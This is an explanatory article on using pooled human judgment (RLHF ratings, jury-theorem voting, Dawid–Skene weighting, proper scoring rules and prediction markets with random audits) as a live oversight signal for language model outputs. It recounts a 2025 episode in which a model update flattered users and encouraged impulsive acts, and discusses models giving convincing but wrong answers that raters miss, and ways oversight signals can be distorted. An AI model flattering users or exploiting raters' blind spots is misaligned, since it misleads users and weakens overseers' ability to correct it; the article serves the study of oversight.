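# Aggregated human judgment as a live oversight signal for AI outputs

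## What it means to oversee a model by pooled judgment

Aggregated human judgment is the combined opinion of many people on one question, which they may express as votes, ratings, bets or stated probabilities. Elections, juries and betting exchanges all produce it. One proposal in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, is to use such judgment to supervise language models while the public is using them. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Raters are the people, paid or unpaid, who judge a model's outputs. An oversight signal is a judgment of an output that somebody uses to block, correct or rank that output, or to train the model. The signal is live if it arrives in time to stop or correct the output, or to steer a model already in use.

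### How ratings train a model today

Companies already train chatbots on human judgment, mostly before release. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that comparisons are collected because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

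From these verdicts the researchers built a reward model, a second model that learns from human ratings to predict how people would rate a new output. It gives every answer a score r, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point gap raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a three-point gap raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model is only an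 approximation and enough optimization will find answers that it scores too highly. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* involves less pooling of judgment than one might expect. A single contractor judged most of the comparisons, and the full version of the paper gives cost as the reason. Two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so on more than a quarter of them a different contractor would have given the opposite verdict. The reward model averages over people, but across thousands of different prompts. Nobody asked ten people about the same answer, as a pooled oversight signal would require.

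Developers have good reason to do without raters when a program can check the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on this stage of training, advises making tasks checkable whenever possible, but says open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't checkable. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies human preferences and rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) as the two dominant forms of supervision for such tasks. Developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic's published documentation for its model Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

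### What goes wrong with the ratings

Some ratings contain almost no information. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public collections of ratings for people who had judged the same thing more than once. One rater had scored an identical exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another had rated two requests for help in sabotaging a reactor's safety systems, which differed only in wording, at 100 and 0 for harmfulness. These are extreme examples, but 16.7% of ratings on equivalent pairs differed by more than 30 points.

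The raters' carelessness seems to bias their ratings in one direction, so adding more raters of the same sort would not average it out, as it would random error. The less consistent half of the raters judged content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, though removing anyone from a small panel will flip some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would be any better.

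Attentive raters have biases too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the familiar ones: longer answers look more helpful, raters prefer fluent wrong answers to halting correct ones, and their standards drift over months. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesizes that shared working conditions also lead many raters to make the same errors. Errors that raters tend to make together, called correlated errors, limit the value of pooling, because a hundred raters who share a mistake may provide only as much information as a handful of independent ones.

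*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses raters who misreport their preferences to influence how the finished model behaves. In the worst case, one such rater among k can ruin the result for everyone by exaggerating a preference about a feature that no one, including that rater, really cares about. A training method that gives raters no reason to misreport can, in the worst case, deliver no more than 1/k of the achievable average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten raters. The paper also offers a median-based method that does much better under extra assumptions. Both worst-case results concern raters who are not paid for accuracy. Paying for accuracy gives raters a reason to report accurately, though a rater with a large enough stake in the outcome may ignore it.

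The most persistent problem is that some outputs are too hard to judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives the example of whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which takes detailed knowledge of medicine and law. A capable model may also produce answers that sound right but are wrong in ways few people would notice. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a system trained only on human verdicts might not learn to distinguish what is true from what people call best. Better pay can make careless raters careful, but it doesn't give them the expertise to spot a subtle legal error. A crowd may include someone who does spot it, and most of the interesting mechanisms are attempts to make that person's judgment count.

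### Three uses of a live signal

A developer could hold an output back until raters have judged it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that inaction is usually a safe fallback when people disagree or a decision might be catastrophic. Waiting seems right for an AI system about to move money or change a power grid, but much less so when someone asks a chatbot what to do about an overdose. Volume is also an obstacle, since a million answers take about 333,000 hours of work if ten raters each spend two minutes on every answer. Holding back is therefore practical only for a small number of outputs that a less labor-intensive filter has already selected.

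A developer could instead release the output and correct it afterwards by attaching a warning, withdrawing the answer or changing the model. Nobody has to wait, and raters only need to look at what someone has flagged, but the first readers get the uncorrected version.

The remaining use of pooled judgments is to keep training the model. No single judgment is urgent, and raters need to judge only a sample of outputs. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the last two steps of their training method can repeat indefinitely, with new comparisons of the current model's answers used to train a new reward model each time. Mistakes in the judgments do more damage in this use, however, because the model learns the raters' habits.

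OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an episode in which user feedback was used both to train a model and to monitor it. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, whose training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had caused this, and that the clicks had probably made it worse by favouring agreeable answers. The release began on a Thursday. By Sunday the company had seen enough, from monitoring that included user feedback, to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

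Before the release, a few expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A trial with a small share of users came out favourably, and OpenAI favoured the users' judgment over the testers'. Its method of pooling judgments lost the information that this minority had provided.

### Facts, preferences, and two separate jobs

Suppose a hundred people are asked whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine, and seventy say yes. Either thirty or seventy of them are mistaken, and a pharmacist can find out which. A correct answer that someone can check independently of the raters is called the ground truth. If the same people were asked whether the chatbot's tone was kind, there may be no ground truth to check their judgments against.

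*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can then overrule them at will. They may supply evidence, about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority because they represent the people whom the model affects. The right way to combine their answers depends on the role. To establish a fact, Coyne would pick knowledgeable raters and might accept a majority verdict. To learn a community's standards, a representative sample is better, and the percentage who give each answer is the finding. Where raters hold authority, the choice of voting rule is a question of fairness, and there is no reason to expect agreement. Coyne advises splitting a rating task into its dimensions and treating each one according to its role. This is good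 advice, but designers can't follow it if they give raters only a single "which is better?" button.

It is easy to confuse elicitation, which means getting each person to report what they actually believe, with aggregation, which means combining many reports into one judgment. A majority vote only aggregates. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that if one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, their ratings can conflict even when they don't disagree about anything, and aggregation can't fix this afterward. Even honest reports can combine into a judgment that makes no sense. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues about the Bradley–Terry fit. Ge and colleagues constructed a case in which the fitted scores rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the lower-ranked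 answer.

### Paying for an honest probability

Suppose a rater knows from experience that one in ten of a model's medical answers contains a serious error. That 10% is the rater's prior, the probability a person assigns before receiving a private signal. The rater then reads a new answer and suspects the dose is too high. This suspicion is the private signal, something that one rater has noticed or knows and the others cannot see. If it arises on 60% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones, then out of 1,000 answers, 60 of the 100 faulty ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones will look suspicious. The rater should now believe that the answer is faulty with probability 60/150, or 40%.

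A flat fee gives a rater who thinks an answer has a 40% chance of being faulty no reason to report 40%. The obvious alternative is worse because it rewards the rater for reporting 0%. It pays q dollars for a stated probability q if the answer proves faulty, and 1 − q dollars if it proves sound. The rater then expects 0.4q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.2q dollars, which is highest at q = 0.

A proper scoring rule is a payment for a stated probability that is highest on average when the person states their real belief. The logarithmic rule pays ln q if the answer is faulty and ln(1 − q) if it is sound, usually on top of a fixed fee. For a rater whose real belief is p, the expected payment and its slope are

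E(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

E′(q) = p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q)

The slope is positive while q is below p, zero at q = p and negative above it, so honesty is the unique maximum. With a fixed fee of $3, the rater who believes 40% faces these payments:

| Stated probability of error | Paid if faulty | Paid if sound | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.70 | $2.89 | $2.02 |
| 40% | $2.08 | $2.49 | $2.33 |
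| 50% | $2.31 | $2.31 | $2.31 |
| 90% | $2.89 | $0.70 | $1.58 |

Honest reporting earns the most on average, but the margin is small. A rater who believes 40% and reports 50% loses only two cents. A rater who never reads the answers and always reports the prior of 10% earns, on average, only about six cents less per answer than one who reads carefully and reports honestly. If careful reading takes five minutes and the rater's time is worth $15 an hour, the payments would have to be about twenty times larger to make reading worthwhile. The proof also assumes that raters care only about their average payment. Those who dislike risk, or who want the model to succeed or fail, may still report a probability they don't believe.

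A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is a best strategy under it. In the strong version, which Kleine Buening and colleagues call strategyproofness, honesty is best whatever the others do. The logarithmic rule achieves this for a rater who cares only about the average payment, because the payment depends only on that rater's own report and the facts. In the weaker version, honesty is best if the others are honest. Universal honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by being the only one to change strategy. There can be more than one equilibrium, as with driving on the left or on the right, so a mechanism with an honest equilibrium may also have one in which raters make little effort.

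This scoring depends on someone eventually learning whether the answer was faulty. Prediction markets, which apply the same scoring to traders in sequence, usually depend on that too. The truth often comes too late for a live signal, and a preference may have no true answer. Some proposals therefore pay raters by comparing their reports with those of other raters.

### The argument in five premises

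The case for pooled judgment as a live oversight signal can now be put as an argument. Its conclusion, that a developer can supervise a model in use this way, needs all five of these premises:

1. Raters hold information about the output. At least some of them notice things that bear on whether it is true, safe or wanted.
2. A mechanism can get them to report it, even when honesty takes effort or goes against the majority.
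3. Pooling removes their errors, which means that the errors are not largely shared.
4. The result comes in time for the use in question.
5. The signal survives people and models that want to distort it.

If each premise had an independent 80% chance of holding for some kind of output, all five would hold about a third of the time. How demanding each premise is also depends on how the judgments are used. Holding an output back depends most on the fourth premise. Continued training can wait for verdicts, but it steadily pushes the model towards whatever the raters get wrong, which makes the fifth harder to satisfy. The third premise has a clear meaning only for judgments of fact. When raters are stating preferences, someone has to decide what would count as an error before asking whether pooling removes it.

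## When many raters are better than one

The hope that pooling will cancel raters' mistakes rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every member has the same probability p of being right and that their errors are independent, so that one member's mistake tells you nothing about whether another is mistaken too. If p is above 50%, the majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For an odd number n of voters, the majority is right with probability

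P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n.

Suppose 11 raters check whether a chatbot's answer contains an error, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The chance of exactly six is 462 × 0.6^6 × 0.4^5, or about 22%, and adding the chances of seven through 11 brings the total to 75%. With 101 such raters, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But larger panels do worse when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. If an answer is so misleading that each rater has only a 40% chance of judging it correctly, the majority is right 25% of the time with 11 raters and about 2% of the time with 101.

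Developers rarely know p, the probability that a single rater is right, but they can estimate it from how often raters agree. OpenAI's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If their errors were independent, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, so each contractor would be right 84% of the time and a majority of three would be right 93% of the time. These estimates are optimistic because two people who make the same mistakes agree more often without being more accurate, and some comparisons have no right answer.

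### What shared errors cost

The assumption of independence does most of the work in the theorem, and it is usually false. Suppose each rater gives an output a score, that the errors in these scores have variance σ², and that the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The error in the average of n scores then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With m independent raters it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters, the number of independent raters whose average would be equally accurate:

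m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Raters | Effective number if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 |

The effective number of independent raters cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between raters' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, a developer who goes from 10 raters to 100 pays ten times as much and gains the equivalent of about half an independent rater. Finding people who make different mistakes would be a much better use of the money.

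The formula applies to averages and is only a rough guide to votes, but votes have a similar ceiling. Suppose one output in five is misleading, and each rater judges those outputs correctly only 30% of the time and the rest 67.5% of the time. Individual accuracy is still 60% overall. A majority vote of 11 raters is now right about 73% of the time, which is not much worse than before. But no crowd can do better than 80%, because a larger crowd is more likely to get the misleading outputs wrong, and those matter most for oversight.

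*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) cites recent analyses of professional forecasts in which a simple average was often only modestly better than a forecaster picked at random. Crowds' reputation for accuracy may come partly from people remembering their successes more than their failures.

### Weighting raters by their reliability

A majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. The Dawid–Skene model (1979) estimates each rater's reliability from the ratings alone. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two steps that alternate until the estimates settle. The first step uses the current estimates of the raters' error rates to calculate how probable each answer is. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates.

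Here is a small example, in which five raters judge six outputs as faulty (F) or sound (S):

| Output | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | S | F | S | F |
| 2 | S | S | F | S | S | S |
| 3 | S | S | S | F | S | S |
| 4 | F | F | F | S | F | F |
| 5 | S | S | S | S | F | S |
| 6 | F | F | S | S | S | S |

The first estimates of the raters' accuracy assume that the majority is always right. A and B match it on five outputs out of six, and C, D and E on four, so their estimated accuracies are 5/6 and 4/6. Someone with an accuracy of 5/6 is five times as likely to call an output faulty when it is faulty as when it is sound. On output 6, A and B therefore each multiply the odds of a fault by five, while C, D and E each halve them. Starting from even odds, this gives odds of 25/8, or a 76% probability that output 6 is faulty, even though three of the five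 raters called it sound.

The next round counts A and B as probably right about output 6. Their estimated accuracy rises to 93%, that of the other three falls to about 54%, and the probability of a fault climbs to 99%. (The full model is a little richer. It estimates separately how often each rater passes faulty outputs and how often they condemn sound ones, and it also estimates what share of outputs is faulty.)

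Six outputs are too few to justify 99% confidence. With so little data, the Dawid–Skene model can rate someone as reliable who was only lucky. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) cites three earlier studies in which a plain majority vote beat Dawid–Skene when there were 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. Weighting should be more useful when raters differ a lot in reliability and each has judged many outputs. A developer that can check some of the answers can also measure reliability directly against the truth.

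The example has another weakness. A and B never disagree, which raises the model's estimate of both raters' skill. But the table could look the same if they had copied their verdicts from the same chatbot.

### Crowds, experts and what nobody knows

Amateurs' pooled judgments can be as good as experts' on some tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) credits Snow and colleagues with showing this in 2008 for several language-labelling tasks, a result that encouraged researchers to build datasets from crowd work. For tasks like these, such as judging the emotion in a headline, any fluent reader has most of the necessary knowledge, so the result may not carry over to specialist subjects such as malpractice law.

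Expert judgment is also a less stable benchmark than the comparison suggests. Zhang and colleagues analysed 10,461 comparisons between pairs of model answers, each judged by two ordinary labelers and two experts. GPT-4's verdicts were more closely related to a human's than the two experts' verdicts were to each other. When experts differ this much about which answer is better, being as good as an expert is not a demanding standard.

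Votes and payments can only draw on what some rater knows or can find out in time. Suppose a chatbot cites a court case, and no rater knows whether the case exists. Their reports would be the same either way, so no formula applied to those reports can reveal the truth. A large enough payment might persuade someone to look the case up.

Pooling can fail well before it reaches this limit. If one rater in a hundred is a lawyer who recognizes that the case is invented, the crowd has the information but a majority vote discards it. Weighting raters by reliability can recover it if the lawyer has a track record, and the "surprisingly popular" rule, discussed later, tries to recover it without one. Knowledge may also be split between raters. If one knows that a pill contains a certain drug and another knows that the drug is dangerous for this patient, each would approve the answer alone, and they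 would need to talk to each other to see the problem.

### Labels without any raters

If a model already knows more than its raters do, a developer might do better to ask the model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). They took models that had learned to predict text but had received no human feedback, had each one label a set of examples, and then trained or prompted it with its own labels. ICM searches for the set of labels with the highest score

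U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, and α sets the balance between P and I. Without I, the search could give every example the same label, which is perfectly predictable. The search usually starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps every change that raises the score and, mostly early on, some that lower it.

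The task in Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot answers, is to pick the more helpful and harmless answer. Training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy on this task, and training on crowdsourced human labels gave 65.5%. On checking solutions to school mathematics problems, training on ICM's labels gave 77.0% and training on correct labels gave 78.1%. On spotting common misconceptions, ICM's labels gave 90.9% and correct labels gave 92.0%.

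Alpaca is therefore the only one of these three tasks on which ICM beat crowdsourced labels, and those labels were not pooled. One person labeled each training example, while the test answers were the majority verdict of four people. Having four people label each training example might well have closed the 2.5-point gap.

Wen and colleagues found a much larger gap on a fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. The model was right about 80% of the time and the human annotators 60%. By the jury theorem, a majority vote of 17 people with 60% accuracy would also be right about 80% of the time if their errors were independent. That is unlikely here, because people who guess an author's gender from a blog post probably rely on the same stereotypes.

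The team also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. An Anthropic reward model gave it about the same average score as an assistant trained on Anthropic's own high-quality human labels. The ICM-trained assistant was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. This result is weaker than the one in the original announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, where an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

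In a follow-up paper, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues came close to ICM's results on Alpaca and the mathematics problems with much simpler methods. On Alpaca, showing the model one example with a random label worked almost as well as showing it several correctly labelled ones. When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. With over ten times as many examples, training on correct labels gained about 10 points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing.

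Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, then tested a range of such methods under harder conditions. In one test, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. In others, nearly all the training examples were correct, or some questions had no objective answer. None of the methods was reliable in any of these conditions. The labels such a method produces can be coherent because they follow a popular belief, just as a majority can agree because its members share a mistake.

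ICM also cannot learn things that only people know. Wen and colleagues invented a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and ICM predicted this judge's preferences no better than chance. So human raters can still contribute even when a model answers factual questions more accurately than they do, because they know what they want and know things about their own circumstances that no training text contains.

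### Raters who ask a chatbot

That contribution disappears if the raters pass the question to a chatbot. Their average accuracy might even improve, since the chatbot may be better informed than they are. But in oversight, the outputs that matter are the ones the model got wrong, and a rater who consults the same model about those is likely to get the same mistake. Suppose each of 11 raters, working alone, has a 60% chance of catching an error. The majority catches 75% of errors. If five of them ask the model that made the error, and it repeats the error, the majority catches it only if the other six all do, which has a probability of 0.6^6, or less than 5%.

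Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, to summarize medical abstracts. About a third of the workers seem to have used a chatbot. The summaries classed as machine-written were individually better, in that they kept more of the key terms, but they were less diverse, with a similarity score of 46% against 27% for the human ones.

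For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk in summer 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026), Asher, Gold and colleagues used keystroke records and found a similar rate on Prolific, about 9% of 928 people.

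The best and most recent measurement comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), for which 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly shared their chat histories and work records. The researchers matched the times to see what the workers had asked ChatGPT during 712,930 pieces of work. About 68% of the workers had used it for help at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved such help, and the rate showed no clear trend between December 2022 and early 2026. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The 1% figure may be too low, because three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers did not have.

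If 1% of ratings were chatbot-assisted, only about one in nine panels of 11 would contain an assisted rating, and pooling would hardly suffer. But oversight work may attract more chatbot use than ordinary surveys. Sehgal and colleagues found that such use was more common on tasks that took longer and paid more, and careful checking of a model's output would have to do both. More than half of the assisted submissions involved attitudes, evaluations or other personal responses, for which the researchers presumably wanted a human opinion.

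Fully automated participants seem to be a smaller problem. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and detected automated agents in 11–16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Differences in human respondents' quality between types of platform mattered several times more than automated agents did. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool, so it had an interest in the result.

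### Catching them

Asking people not to use a chatbot helps a little. In the experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, a direct request lowered estimated use from 28% to 24%. Combining the request with showing the text as an image, which workers can't copy, lowered it to 16%. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

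To spot chatbot use, researchers mostly look for odd prose and unusually fast completion. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds had noticed chatbot use, and 28 of those 44 named fast completion as a sign. Speed may be a poor clue, since the people Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant. An odd question about whom participants would like to have dinner with worked better. Of the 46 flagged participants, 16 named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153.

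None of this helps much when the rater only clicks a button. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included fixed-form answers such as choices or ratings, but the chatbot check described in Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* works only on free text. Workers also had little to lose, since researchers paid them in all 60 cases where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI and a payment decision had been made.

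Zhang and colleagues propose a way to detect raters who copy a chatbot, using only the answers the raters submit. The developer puts the same questions to a chatbot and groups them by its answers. Within a group, raters gain credit when they agree with another rater on the same question and lose credit when their answer to one question matches another rater's answer to a different one. Someone who copies the chatbot gives much the same answer throughout the group, so the gains and losses roughly cancel. Attentive raters notice differences between the questions and agree with each other on the same question more often than chance would produce.

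In a test of the method, simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4, replaced some of the real labelers in the preference data. Given one cheat and one original labeler, the method scored the cheat lower 85% of the time. Dawid–Skene did so 68% of the time, and its performance fell as more raters copied the chatbot, because it treats agreement as evidence of skill. The method works best when the developer's reference answers come from the same model the cheats are using. A developer can easily query its own model, but it can't know which other chatbot a rater is using.

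## Prediction markets: how bets are scored, settled and how accurate they are

In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price of the bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability of the event. To oversee an AI, a developer could offer a contract that pays $1 if an expert audit finds a particular answer wrong and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 80 cents, the traders collectively think an error is about 80% likely. Betting both elicits and aggregates judgments, because someone who thinks the price is too low can expect to profit by buying, and the purchase raises the price that everyone else sees.

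On most exchanges, a bet needs somebody to take the other side. That works for a presidential election, but few people will be reading the same chatbot answer at the same moment. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) describes a market that avoids this problem because a sponsor's software always offers to trade.

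### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Hanson starts from the logarithmic payment for a stated probability and lets people take turns. The sponsor posts an opening probability. Anyone may then replace the current probability with a new one, and earns the score of the new one minus the score of the old one. A trader who moves the probability of an error from r to r′ receives

b ln(r′ / r) if the audit finds an error

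b ln((1 − r′) / (1 − r)) if it does not

where b is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses, and a negative result means that the trader pays. Suppose b is $100 and the market opens at 50%. Trader A moves the price to 80%, and trader B then moves it back to 60%.

| | Move | If the audit finds an error | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader A | 50% to 80% | +$47.0 | −$91.6 |
| Trader B | 80% to 60% | −$28.8 | +$69.3 |
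| Both together | 50% to 60% | +$18.2 | −$22.3 |

If trader A believes that an error is 80% likely, the trade has an expected gain of 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6, or about $19. The expected gain would be about $17 if A stopped at 70% and about $15 if A went on to 90%, so a trader does best by moving the price to match their real belief.

Most people would rather buy shares than report probabilities, and the same market can run that way. *LOPMM* (2026) sets out the formulas. If traders hold y shares that pay $1 for "wrong" and n shares that pay $1 for "not wrong", the software keeps track of a cost function

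C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of one more "wrong" share is

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

which always lies between 0 and 1. To take the price from 50% to 80%, trader A buys 138.6 shares. C rises from $69.3 to $160.9, so the shares cost $91.6, or 66 cents each on average. If the audit finds an error they pay $138.6, a profit of $47.0, as before.

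Since each trader in effect pays off the previous one, the sponsor pays only for the total movement from the opening price to the closing one. The most the sponsor can lose on a yes/no question that opens at 50% is b ln 2, or $69 in this example, which happens only if traders become certain of the correct outcome. With n outcomes the limit is b ln n. Raising b gives people more reason to trade, but it also raises the maximum loss. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) proves that no choice of formula avoids this tradeoff, since any market maker that guarantees a given level of liquidity must accept a minimum worst-case loss.

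The earlier example of a careful rater gives a rough budget. The logarithmic payments there had to be about twenty times larger to make reading worthwhile, which corresponds to a b of about $20 in a market. Hanson shows that if the market opens at the prior of 10% and traders end up certain of the truth, the sponsor pays on average b times the entropy of the opening probabilities. That comes to $6.50 per answer, or $6.5 million for a million answers, not including the cost of auditors.

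The bill stays the same however many people trade, which is an advantage over paying every rater. But a second reader who spots the same flaw earns little or nothing because the price has already moved, so the market gives people only a weak reason to double-check each other. If only one person trades, the result is that person's opinion. In an earlier paper, *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson presents this as a strength, because the market still works as a scoring rule for one forecaster, whereas an ordinary exchange would have no trades.

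The logarithmic rule also suits long answers because people can bet on one claim given another without changing the estimate for the second. For instance, a bet that the dose is wrong if the drug is right doesn't change the estimated probability that the drug is right. Hanson proves that no other market scoring rule has this property when there are at least three possible outcomes. Covering every combination of claims costs the sponsor no more than covering the claims one by one, though calculating the prices can take impractically long.

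### Who decides which bets win

All of this assumes an audit. Settling bets, or deciding which ones to pay, is easy for an election because officials certify the result, but nobody certifies a chatbot's answers. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Mantic Monday*, describes how the two largest betting platforms settle bets. At Kalshi, a staff member decides. At Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and those on the losing side forfeit their stakes to the winners. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) estimates how large the rewards would have to be to give these voters a reason to check the facts.

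By Alexander's figures, the two platforms together settle about 6,000 markets a month, far fewer than the number of outputs a popular chatbot produces. Carefully drafted questions can still be ambiguous. For example, traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, then disagreed about whether the jacket he wore counted as one.

If a developer had experts settle every bet, the betting would only provide an earlier estimate of the experts' verdicts. To reduce the experts' work as well, the developer has to settle most bets without them or leave most bets unsettled.

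### Auditing a random few

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, proposed leaving most bets unsettled. In *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (a DAO is an organization that runs on rules written in software), he imagines a social network full of scams, with a trustworthy but slow moderator called Doug. Anyone can bet on whether Doug would approve a post. A day or two later, Doug reviews a random sample of posts, perhaps less than 0.01% of them. Bettors on the remaining posts get their money back. Since any post might be in the sample, people have a reason to bet on all of them, and the network can hide a post as soon as the odds favor rejection.

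The same design would work for chatbot answers, with an expert auditor as Doug. If the developer draws the sample at random, the chance of an audit multiplies every possible gain and loss by the same number. Setting the honest price therefore remains a trader's best choice, whatever the other traders do, at least for someone who trades once. This guarantee is stronger than those of the alternatives below, but it requires that nobody can predict or influence the draw and that the auditor doesn't trade. The price is also available long before the audit, so it can serve as a live signal.

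However, voiding most bets makes each one worth very little. If the developer audits 1% of answers, trader A's expected gain falls from $19 to 19 cents. Multiplying b by 100 restores the $19 without changing the sponsor's average bill, because the sponsor settles only one market in a hundred. But trader A now has to put up $9,163 to move the price from 50% to 80%. A trader with only $100 to stake could move it to 50.5%. At Buterin's audit rate of 0.01%, the move to 80% would take more than $900,000. Random audits therefore reduce the need for experts but require more capital from traders, and the people best able to spot a mistake in a medical answer may not have much to spare.

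Buterin also suggests making an audit more likely when people have bet more on a post. This would direct the expert's time to the outputs people care most about, but traders could then influence the chance of an audit, and the simple proof of honesty would no longer apply.

Buterin's own version has no sponsor. People bet against each other, so someone who correctly bets against a scam earns nothing unless somebody else bets in its favour. Buterin expects scammers to provide this money by backing their own posts. He rejects a subsidy because a spammer could post junk, bet against it and collect the subsidy. An AI developer faces a similar risk if users can choose which answers get a market, since a user could provoke the model into an error and then bet against the answer. The developer would have to pick the answers itself.

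In the discussion under the proposal, one developer reported running an experimental version on a Reddit forum about cryptocurrency. The software removed a post if the bets stayed against it for an hour. The developer mainly worried that most bets against spam would go uncontested but still cost money to place.

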